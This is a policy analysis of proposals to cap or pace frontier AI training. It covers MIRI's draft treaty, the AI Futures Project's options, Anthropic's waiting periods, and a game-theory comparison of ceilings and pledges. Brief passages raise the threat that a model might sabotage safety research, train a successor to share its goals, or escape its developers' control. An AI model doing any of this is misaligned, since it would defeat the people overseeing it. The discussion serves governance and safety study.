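Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

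## Proposals to cap AI training or slow its pace

As of December 2026, no law in force forbids developers to train models above a certain size. The most detailed proposal for such a ban is a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades. Other proposals would reserve shares of a company's computing power for approved purposes, or make the company wait before using a new model for AI research. Anthropic has begun a few such measures on its own.

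### What the draft treaty would ban

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those above 10²². It would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further. According to the draft, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so governments could no longer stop people from using them, but they could still prevent large improvements.

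The main limit is a hundredth of the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53 and a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, so a company could not lawfully train any model large enough to reach either threshold.

The counting rule keeps developers from lowering their count by using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one operation, and a 32-bit operation counts as two.

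The rule is less clear about several runs on the same model. SB 53 counts later training toward the original total, but the draft does not state that consecutive runs are added together. A developer could argue that ten runs of just under 10²³ FLOP on an old model were all legal. Inspectors would have to prevent this by refusing approval, which each run would be large enough to require.

The draft treaty limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs, whereas START limited how many weapons a country had. Its closest precedent, which MIRI cites, is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons each but did not limit their number. A limit per run makes sense if the danger comes from one extremely capable model, because many small models do not add up to a large one.

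MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses FLOP as a proxy. The researchers warn that their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses" and would need more study. They deliberately chose low limits because a limit that is too low would deprive people of some useful AI, while MIRI believes one that is too high could lead to human extinction. Readers who think extinction is very unlikely will probably reject such a low limit, even if they agree with the counting rule.

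According to the draft treaty, better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given ability to about a third every year. After four years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that had once needed about 8 × 10²⁵. The draft would therefore also restrict the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. This differs greatly from New START, which allowed both sides to modernise their missiles.

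### Inspectors, hidden chips and enforcement

The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could later admit other members. Both would have to agree to any decision. MIRI expects nearly all other countries to sign as ordinary parties, under pressure from the two leading powers and to get access to AI chips.

The draft would require every country to move its AI chips into declared sites within 120 days, except for clusters no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would then show whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

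| Size of cluster, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | No duty to declare it |

A country could break the main limit in less than two weeks with a cluster that foreign intelligence agencies might not find. To address this, MIRI proposes adding other sources of information, such as sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. These would work better in a country with a free press and independent courts.

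The limit on further training of existing models is easier to break. A small group with sixteen undeclared chips could take a powerful published model and train it past the legal limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. MIRI acknowledges that the cut-off for declaring chips might have to fall to eight, which would double the time.

A developer planning a supervised training run would have to hand over all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. Because supervision starts at about a week of computing on 16 chips, an American university would need a Chinese official's signature for a fairly modest project. Under New START, by contrast, inspectors only had to compare the number of warheads on a missile with the declared number.

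A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or order the country to give up hardware. As a last resort, the draft allows any party with credible evidence to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Under New START, a party's strongest options were to respond in kind or withdraw.

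Enforcement is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council could order an inspection of a suspicious site with 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only by consensus. If China suspected a hidden cluster in Nevada, the United States could veto both the inspection and any finding that it had cheated. China would still have its own intelligence and the right to attack without the council's approval. The threat of attack might deter a small country from cheating, but it is much less believable against another nuclear power.

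MIRI acknowledges that neither government is worried enough to sign. It proposes building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Four ways to slow American developers

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published four options that Congress or the president could in principle impose on American companies without China's agreement. They had worked on the options for less than a week and called them tentative. They suggested starting with the easiest and moving towards the better but more difficult ones, choosing only one of the middle two.

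1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work that the company publishes. Outside auditors would check the shares.
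3. A limit on which models may do AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
4. A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would judge. The example is that a company must cause less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe a month.

The second option reserves 95 per cent of a company's chips for published safety work and customer service, leaving 5 per cent for undisclosed work on new capabilities. A company with a million chips would have 50,000 for training its next model and all other work. If it had previously used half its chips for training and research, the number available for them would fall by nine-tenths.

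The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety work. A company could label almost any research "safety", but it would have to publish the code and results, so its competitors would gain as much from any advance as it did. Customer service would be harder to define, because an outside firm could rent the company's models to do AI research, and the auditors would have to decide whether that use belonged in the 70 per cent.

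A fixed share also does not limit the total amount of computing. If the company in the example bought nine million more chips, it could use 5 per cent of its ten million, or 500,000, for training, as many as it did before. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the government test models regularly and raise the minimum shares if their abilities are growing too fast.

The nine-month rule would limit the use of AI to build better AI. A model that finished training on 1 January could not help develop its successor until 1 October. This would also give people nine months to study a model before it could sabotage research or train a successor to share its goals. The company could keep using older models for research in the meantime, so progress would slow but not stop.

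The fourth option comes closest to limiting the danger itself, and the AI Futures Project considers it the best in principle. Companies would have a reason to adopt safer algorithms even if those algorithms needed ten times as much computing. But if a company stayed exactly at the limit of 1 per cent a month for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 11 per cent. For five companies at the limit, with independent risks, it would be about 45 per cent. The limit would have to be far lower to be reassuring, and assessors cannot yet measure such risks precisely enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. The AI Futures Project admits that the judgments would be subjective, and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them.

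The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed incentives triggered by thresholds instead of a cap. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that passed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as building applications. Companies would lose less than under the AI Futures plan, but the slowdown would depend on the size of the incentives.

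### The employees' letter

The AI Futures Project wrote its options in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers published on 28 July 2026. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

The letter is more cautious than much of the reaction to it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down immediately. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the tools would be there in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter proposes no limit, date or threshold, which probably helped it attract so many signatures, including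 those of senior executives.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem behind the case for government help. Many AI leaders had come to think that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause.

### Amodei's plan and what Anthropic has done

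Amodei proposed a way out of this problem in September 2026, in three steps. Anthropic could take only one of them by itself.

That step is embedded evaluators. A team from an outside organisation such as METR would have continuing access to a company's systems, much as an employee does. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once and has since begun working with evaluators.

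In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress without checks. Some measures would also need government help. The last step is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, which only states can negotiate.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he does not want a halt. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

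On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic adopted its own speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

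| Measure | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has announced a similar programme |
| 14-day wait before a new model does AI research | Each company | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment |
| Six-week delay to the next model's training | Each company | Announced by Anthropic |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every developer | Congress | Proposal |
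| Shared limits on the rate of progress | Companies and democratic governments | Proposal |
| Limits that include China | National governments | Proposal |

Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop altogether, thinks in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. The two-to-three-month wait that Amodei proposes writing into law would add up to 12 to 18 months, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait to four and a half years. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could use the previous model while they waited.

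Anthropic calls its waiting period a first small step, and it is very small by Amodei's own standard. The 14 days and the six-week delay total eight weeks, less than a sixth of the shorter delay he hopes for. The company also started from a fast pace. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The waiting period is still easier to verify than most company pledges, because evaluators inside Anthropic can check whether the company used a particular model for research during a given fortnight.

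### Whether anyone could check

The common objection that nobody could verify a cap on training is weak when a government imposes the cap on its own companies. Auditors could read a company's computing records, interview its staff and threaten legal penalties, as tax inspectors do.

Verification between rival states is much harder. One method is recomputation, in which an inspector reruns a task that the other side says its chips performed and compares the results. A country that trained a new model while claiming to serve customers would struggle to produce matching results. In the comments on *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the inspector would need the model's weights, so the United States would have to give its best models to China. The reply was that this was a big drawback, but that research on splitting a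 model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it might let an inspector check the work without obtaining the whole model.

Inspectors would also have to allow for small differences between two honest runs of the same task, since large systems do not always repeat a calculation exactly. This problem looks easier to solve. According to the same LessWrong page, DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model describes exactly repeatable results with little loss of speed.

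The draft treaty's ban on research would be the hardest part to check. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But it concedes that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Arms inspectors have never had to verify that a small group was not developing a particular idea. Proposals that rely on counting chips are much more practical.

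Security measures built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. The draft cites an estimate that developing versions that could resist a hostile state would take two to five years, and MIRI knew of no significant progress since. Until they are ready, the draft's plan depends on inspectors inside the data centres.

### Who keeps the lead

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that competition is pushing companies to take risks, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leading company can gain from a slowdown even if its reasons are sincere, because it has less to fear from rivals that cannot catch up.

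Amodei responds that governments should impose the same rules on everyone, and his November essay is mostly about legislation. Uniform rules address the complaint about self-regulation, but they can still preserve a lead. Under the AI Futures Project's shares, a company with two million chips would keep 100,000 for capability work and one with 200,000 would keep 10,000, so the larger company would still have ten times as many.

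Under a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training, weaker developers could gradually catch up in new models. But companies could keep selling larger models they had already trained, which nobody else could legally match from scratch. At first, the treaty would therefore protect the companies that had moved fastest before it took effect.

MIRI openly accepts that its treaty would give up the American technological lead. Amodei wants to keep that lead. He supports talks with China while the United States maintains its chip export controls, and he argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Chinese negotiators have little reason to agree to a slower race on those terms because, as Salib argues, China would remain permanently second.

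The AI Futures Project partly answers the worry that rules for American companies would let China win. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models, and may steal American algorithms and weights. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This argument works while China is clearly behind, but it weakens as Chinese companies get closer to the frontier and fails if a Chinese developer takes the lead.

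### Antitrust law and the government's powers

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) concluded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent one. A judge might accept that a pause made the public safer, but companies would have to risk being sued before they knew whether a judge would.

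Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Companies can seek that support together, since courts protect joint requests for regulation. If Congress orders all companies to slow down, they don't need an agreement with each other. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence in antitrust cases when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The Trump administration used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Antitrust law is therefore a much stronger objection to a private deal than to a cap set by law.

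A president may not be able to impose a cap without Congress. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A reader commenting on the project's post pointed out that no existing statute mentions training runs, limits on capabilities or the allocation of computing power. The president would have to stretch a general emergency law. The Supreme Court recently made that harder by ruling, six to three, that one of the main such laws did not authorise tariffs in peacetime. The project may be right about what is technically possible, but companies could probably delay such an order in court for longer than the nine months the project's rule is meant to gain.

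The Trump administration has taken a different approach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of its September agreement with six AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei welcomed the agreement because it called for outside checks similar to his embedded evaluators, but it did not include his proposal for limits on the rate of progress.

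### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have talked about AI since at least May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei praised the channel as a hotline. The channel could help if an AI system attacked networks in both countries and each government suspected the other.

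Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not describe them (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

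None of these agreements sets a numerical limit on FLOP or chips, requires a waiting period, or provides a way for the two countries to inspect each other's data centres. The hotline is one of the preparatory steps that MIRI recommends before a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their own hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972.

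## Which structure copes better with defection

Evidence on how a numerical limit for AI would hold up comes from agreements in other fields and from the companies' own pledges. Parties have defected from nearly all of them, in one or more of four ways.

| Agreement | Hidden breach | Open weakening | Formal exit | Staying outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties (ceiling) | Some governments understated the size of their ships | Members raised limits under escalator clauses | Japan gave notice in 1934 | France and Italy refused the 1930 totals |
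| US–Russian arms treaties (ceiling) | Russia built a missile that the INF Treaty banned | Russia suspended New START in 2023 | The US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019 | China |
| Kyoto Protocol (ceiling) | No important case | None, since a new target took an amendment | Canada gave notice in 2011 | The US; later Japan and Russia |
| Montreal Protocol (ceiling) | Factories in eastern China released CFC-11 after 2012 | None by one party alone | None | None |
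| Paris Agreement (pledge) | Little to hide, since missing a target breaks no rule | The US dropped its targets; others set targets weaker than their trends | The US, twice | Almost none |
| Seoul commitments and company frameworks (pledge) | Outsiders usually cannot tell | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | No procedure; old pledges lapse quietly | DeepSeek |
| California and New York laws (enforced pledge) | OpenAI denies an alleged breach in California | Lawful if the company publishes its reasons | None for a developer above the triggers | Developers below the triggers |
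| EU AI Act and code (enforced pledge) | None established | Possible, but the Commission can order safeguards | A company can leave the code but not the Act | Meta refused the code but must obey the Act |

Every confirmed hidden breach was of a ceiling. A party that is allowed to lower its own target has little reason to hide missing it, so this probably doesn't mean that governments and companies are more honest under pledges.

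Ceilings have lost more through formal exit. Canada escaped Kyoto's penalty by leaving before anyone could apply it (see "Kyoto and Paris"), so the penalty could never hurt Canada more than leaving did. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because its trade bans also applied to any country that left (see "Revising a ceiling: the naval treaties and the Montreal Protocol").

### What counts as a breach

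A ceiling and a counting rule let two governments that distrust each other agree on what would count as a violation. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, so each knew in advance when it would be entitled to respond and when its own cheating would entitle the other side to respond.

A numerical ceiling copes with defection only as well as its counting rule allows. Specialists still dispute whether Russia's Oreshnik missile fell under New START (see "START and New START"), and MIRI's draft AI treaty does not specify whether ten training runs just below a limit count together as one run above it.

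Anthropic broke no rule when it dropped its promise to pause (see "How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own safety limits"), so critics could only call the new policy weaker. A legal penalty does not fully solve this problem. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, the two sides argued about what OpenAI had meant by its own framework (see "Laws that hold developers to frameworks they write themselves").

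One advantage of pledges is that everyone can see a published weakening immediately. By contrast, public proof that Russia had broken the INF Treaty came twelve years after the first American accusation. Rivals could respond to a weaker pledge the same day, but they would first have to agree that it deserved a response, and a company can loosen its framework in steps too small to provoke one. A rival's easiest response is to loosen its own safeguards, as OpenAI's framework allows in some circumstances, and the public bears most of the resulting risk.

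### How long a breach can stay hidden

No court can force a great power to obey a ceiling. Each side obeys mainly because it expects that if it cheats, the other will stop obeying too. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which shows when that expectation is enough to keep both sides obeying.

Suppose two rivals decide every month whether to stay below a ceiling. If both do, each gets a payoff of R that month. If both exceed it, each gets P, which is lower. A rival that exceeds it while the other complies gets T, which is higher than R. A payoff next month is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is below 1, and a payoff two months away is worth δ² times as much. The discount can reflect impatience or the chance that the contest will be over by then.

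Each side complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races for good. Discovery takes L months. The value of complying for ever is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A cheater gets T for L months and P in every month after that, which is worth

[T(1 − δᴸ) + Pδᴸ] / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T − δᴸ(T − P). Rearranged, the condition is

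**δᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

If T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. When L is six months, δᴸ is 0.53 and restraint is still the better choice, but at seven months δᴸ falls to 0.48 and cheating becomes the better choice.

| Months before discovery | δᴸ | Value of cheating | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 28.0 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 41.7 | 60 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 57.5 | 60 |
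| 7 | 0.48 | 61.7 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 77.4 | 60 |

These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a government gains from a month of secret AI training, and the tolerable lag is sensitive to both the payoffs and δ. If δ is 0.95, restraint survives a lag of up to 13 months, but if δ is 0.8 it survives only three. Doubling T to 20 cuts the tolerable lag from six months to two. If both sides think racing is dangerous enough to make P equal to −10, the tolerable lag rises to 15 months.

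The lag also includes response time, because a cheater keeps its advantage until the other side has found the breach, decided what to do and resumed competing. If the honest side first had to build a data centre, which has taken at least four months, inspectors in the example would have only two months to find the breach. A government that kept spare chips could respond much sooner.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither side gains by stopping alone. The condition also leaves out the harm to the honest side while the other cheats, which might lead a cautious government to refuse a deal even if the other side would not gain overall from cheating.

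The model also explains why governments leave lawfully. A party that gives notice warns its rivals, so it gets little or none of the extra payoff from secret cheating. It leaves because it would rather race than stay in the agreement, so P is higher than R for that party. The right-hand side of the condition is then above 1. Since δᴸ cannot exceed 1, no inspections would make the party stay. Japan was in roughly this position in 1934.

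### If one breach wins outright

The model assumes that the honest side can always punish a cheater later. Suppose instead that four months of secret work gives the cheater a lead that nobody can reverse. If discovery takes six months, the punishment never comes. The cheater gets at least T every month forever, which is worth 100 in the example, compared with 60 for complying. Even a patient side would cheat, because T is higher than R in every month. To deter cheating, inspectors would have to find the breach and the other side would have to stop it within the first four months.

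Arms control rarely had to deal with hidden breaches that could give one country a decisive advantage, because a breach of New START small enough to hide would not have changed the balance of power. Controls on CFCs did not face this problem either, since no country could gain such an advantage from a secret stock of refrigerant.

Which structure copes better with defection in AI depends on how quickly a lead grows. Secretly passing MIRI's proposed ceiling would not by itself put a developer ahead, because larger models already exist. But if models can greatly speed up the research that produces their successors, a secret lead of a few months might grow. A ceiling would then have to include rules that prevent breaches, such as requiring chips to be kept at declared sites.

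Danger to the cheater has the opposite effect, because a government that thinks a secret model might escape its control expects to gain less from cheating. If T falls to 6 or below in the example, cheating is never worthwhile, however long the lag. Warnings that a dangerous model would threaten the country that built it may therefore strengthen a treaty as much as better inspections would, if governments believe them.

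### High compliance with easy promises

All the countries that retained their Kyoto targets met them, and most governments eventually file their Paris pledges. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn against treating such records as proof that an agreement works. They were responding to scholars who found that states usually comply with treaties even with little enforcement, and who concluded that the occasional failures called for better information, technical help and discussion instead of punishment.

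A low rate of treaty violations does not show that enforcement is unnecessary, because governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid the ones they expect to break. Downs and his co-authors compare scholars who overlook this to a school board member who checks whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras by counting wrong notes. She finds no more than in a district that still rehearses, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

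A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment. In an example about tariffs, Downs and colleagues calculate that the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, while even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

They find that many arms treaties with good compliance required little. SALT II would have let the number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty required more and was breached more often. Two American aircraft carriers displaced almost 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced. According to a historian they cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic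 politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

Oil tankers provide good evidence that enforcement matters. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive, but compliance was almost perfect, because inspectors could see them and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The AI equivalent would be a limit on chips or data centres, which inspectors can also see, backed by the power to shut them down.

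The argument is weaker for the Montreal Protocol, which Downs and colleagues count as shallow because producers were already willing to make the early cuts. That is plausible for the halving agreed in 1987 but less so for the complete ban that followed. However, trade measures backed the ban, and Downs and colleagues would expect a deep treaty to need that kind of enforcement.

A good compliance record under pledge and review does not show that the same parties would keep to a strict limit. A developer can keep every promise in its framework because the promises require little. Anthropic's original promise to pause required much more, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to act on it. MIRI's proposed ceiling would require more still, which is why its enforcement provisions go as far as bombing data centres.

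### Pledges in the laboratory

Economists have tested pledge and review by running games with and without a review. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg put 195 students at a German university in groups of five.

Each player had five chips worth 10 cents and fifteen worth €1. Each chip given up paid every member of the group 5 cents, or 25 cents in total, so on these payments alone the group gained from giving up cheap chips but not expensive ones. However, if the group gave up 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100. The group had only 25 cheap chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up expensive ones.

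Players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Then they announced nonbinding individual pledges and contributed their chips in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 to 6 after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Review raised the targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Grading after the pledges or between the stages did not change players' contributions by a statistically significant amount. When grading came at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher than with no review, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine, so the result is suggestive at best.

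Free riders were a major reason groups failed. The most successful groups had almost no members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while groups that were certain to lose the €20 had between one and two on average. When other players saw these low contributions, they gave less in the second stage. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but players who pledged a lot often did too.

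The students played for real money only once, so the experiment could not test a ratchet or a reputation that builds up over years. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a longer game, in which 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three for 18 rounds. Each player chose how much to produce, and higher total production raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out that round's earnings. In some versions, players pledged a maximum every three rounds, voted on the pledges and decided whether to join. Some versions also fined those who joined for each unit they produced above their pledge, and some let players rate one another, with a tree planted in the winner's name.

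Neither pledges nor fines reduced production. Players averaged 23.5 units with no agreement, 23.6 with pledges and 24.0 with pledges and fines, while 19.2 would have been best for the group. They kept their pledges at least 90 per cent of the time, and fines raised that to almost 98 per cent. But even in the version with the most ambitious pledges, only a third of the pledges were below what the player had already been producing.

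This is the laboratory result closest to California's SB 53, which also penalises a party for breaking a promise it wrote itself. The comparison is imperfect because the players could opt out and large developers cannot. Still, the result suggests that fines make people keep their promises without making them promise more.

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got a much better result by letting players reject pledges. Two players each pledged part of a sum of money to a joint project, and if either rejected the pair of pledges, both received a fallback payment instead. The option to reject raised the players' joint earnings in every version of the game. When both fallbacks were fixed and equal, the improvement lasted for all twenty rounds, whereas cooperation in such games usually declines. A player could safely offer a lot because they could see the other's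 offer and refuse a bad deal.

Neither Paris nor the Seoul commitments give anyone that veto. The EU comes closer, since the European Commission can require safeguards from a company whose framework it finds inadequate. Governments could also make their own pledges conditional on a rival's, although a two-player veto would be much harder to reproduce among twenty companies.

### Whether shame can replace penalties

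Supporters of pledge and review expect public criticism to serve in place of penalties. Tingley and Tomz tested this in four survey experiments on American adults, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. The first, in 2018, had 2,884 participants. All read about a future in which the United States joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25 per cent. Each then read one of three randomly assigned outcomes: the government had passed no new laws, had cut emissions by 5 per cent, or had cut them by the full 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

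| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 17% | 16% |
| 5 per cent cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25 per cent cut, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism lowered approval of a government that had done part of what it promised. It made almost no difference to a government that had kept its word, or to one that had done nothing, because most people already disapproved of the latter. Without foreign criticism, approval was only nine points higher for a government that made the full 25 per cent cut than for one that made a 5 per cent cut. If foreign countries criticised only a government that fell short, the difference was about 30 points.

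When the government admitted its critics were right and promised to do better, shaming lowered its approval by 8 points instead of 22. When it told other countries not to meddle, the drop was still 16 points. In the last experiment, it made little difference whether the critics were American allies. Approval of the 5 per cent cut fell among both Democrats and Republicans, but more among Democrats.

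A voluntary promise can also raise public support for action before anyone breaks it. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, found much higher public support for emission controls in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the country set its own target.

These surveys measured opinions about an imaginary government, and everyone in the shaming groups read the criticism, which real voters may never hear. Customers, employees and investors also matter more to AI companies than voters do, and no one has run the same experiment on them.

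The criticism that participants read also accused the government of breaking its promise. A government that first lowered its pledge to 5 per cent, then met it, would not face that accusation. The experiments did not test this case, but Anthropic did the same when it changed its policy before the policy required it to pause. Shame probably works better against a party that misses a fixed commitment than against one that changes its commitment before missing it.

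### Threatening to throttle China

Threatening to throttle China would be a stronger form of pressure. Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed this in October 2026 as a way to get a mutual deal on pacing, on the premise that China will refuse any deal that keeps it second.

That premise fits the model well. Suppose the deal is worth 1 a month to China because it locks in an American lead, while racing is worth 2. China would refuse, however good the inspections were. If throttling reduced China's payoff by 4 a month for as long as it kept racing, racing would be worth −2 and China would be better off signing.

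But the deal would be fragile, because with the other numbers unchanged, China would comply only if the United States could detect and answer a breach within two months. If the United States instead offered terms worth 6 to China, China would comply even if detection and response took six months, and without any threat. So although pressure can get a party to sign, better terms do more to keep it from cheating afterwards.

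Washington also has to be willing to carry out the threat. If throttling means restricting trade in general, recent experience is discouraging. RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* recounts that when the Trump administration raised tariffs on China early in 2025, Beijing responded with tariffs on farm goods and fuel, antitrust investigations of American technology companies and tighter export controls on critical minerals. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* reports that China controls about 70 per cent of the world's rare earth supply and that supply chains rerouted around earlier American tariffs.

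By the end of 2025 the United States and China had reached a truce. Washington then held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The following spring, negotiators were discussing a package of about $30 billion in goods as a first step in rolling back tariffs (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that an American president would accept losses on that scale over an AI agreement.

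Restricting chips and computing power would be a more credible threat, because it would hurt the United States less and affect AI directly. American policy on this is also unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects policy to fall somewhere in between.

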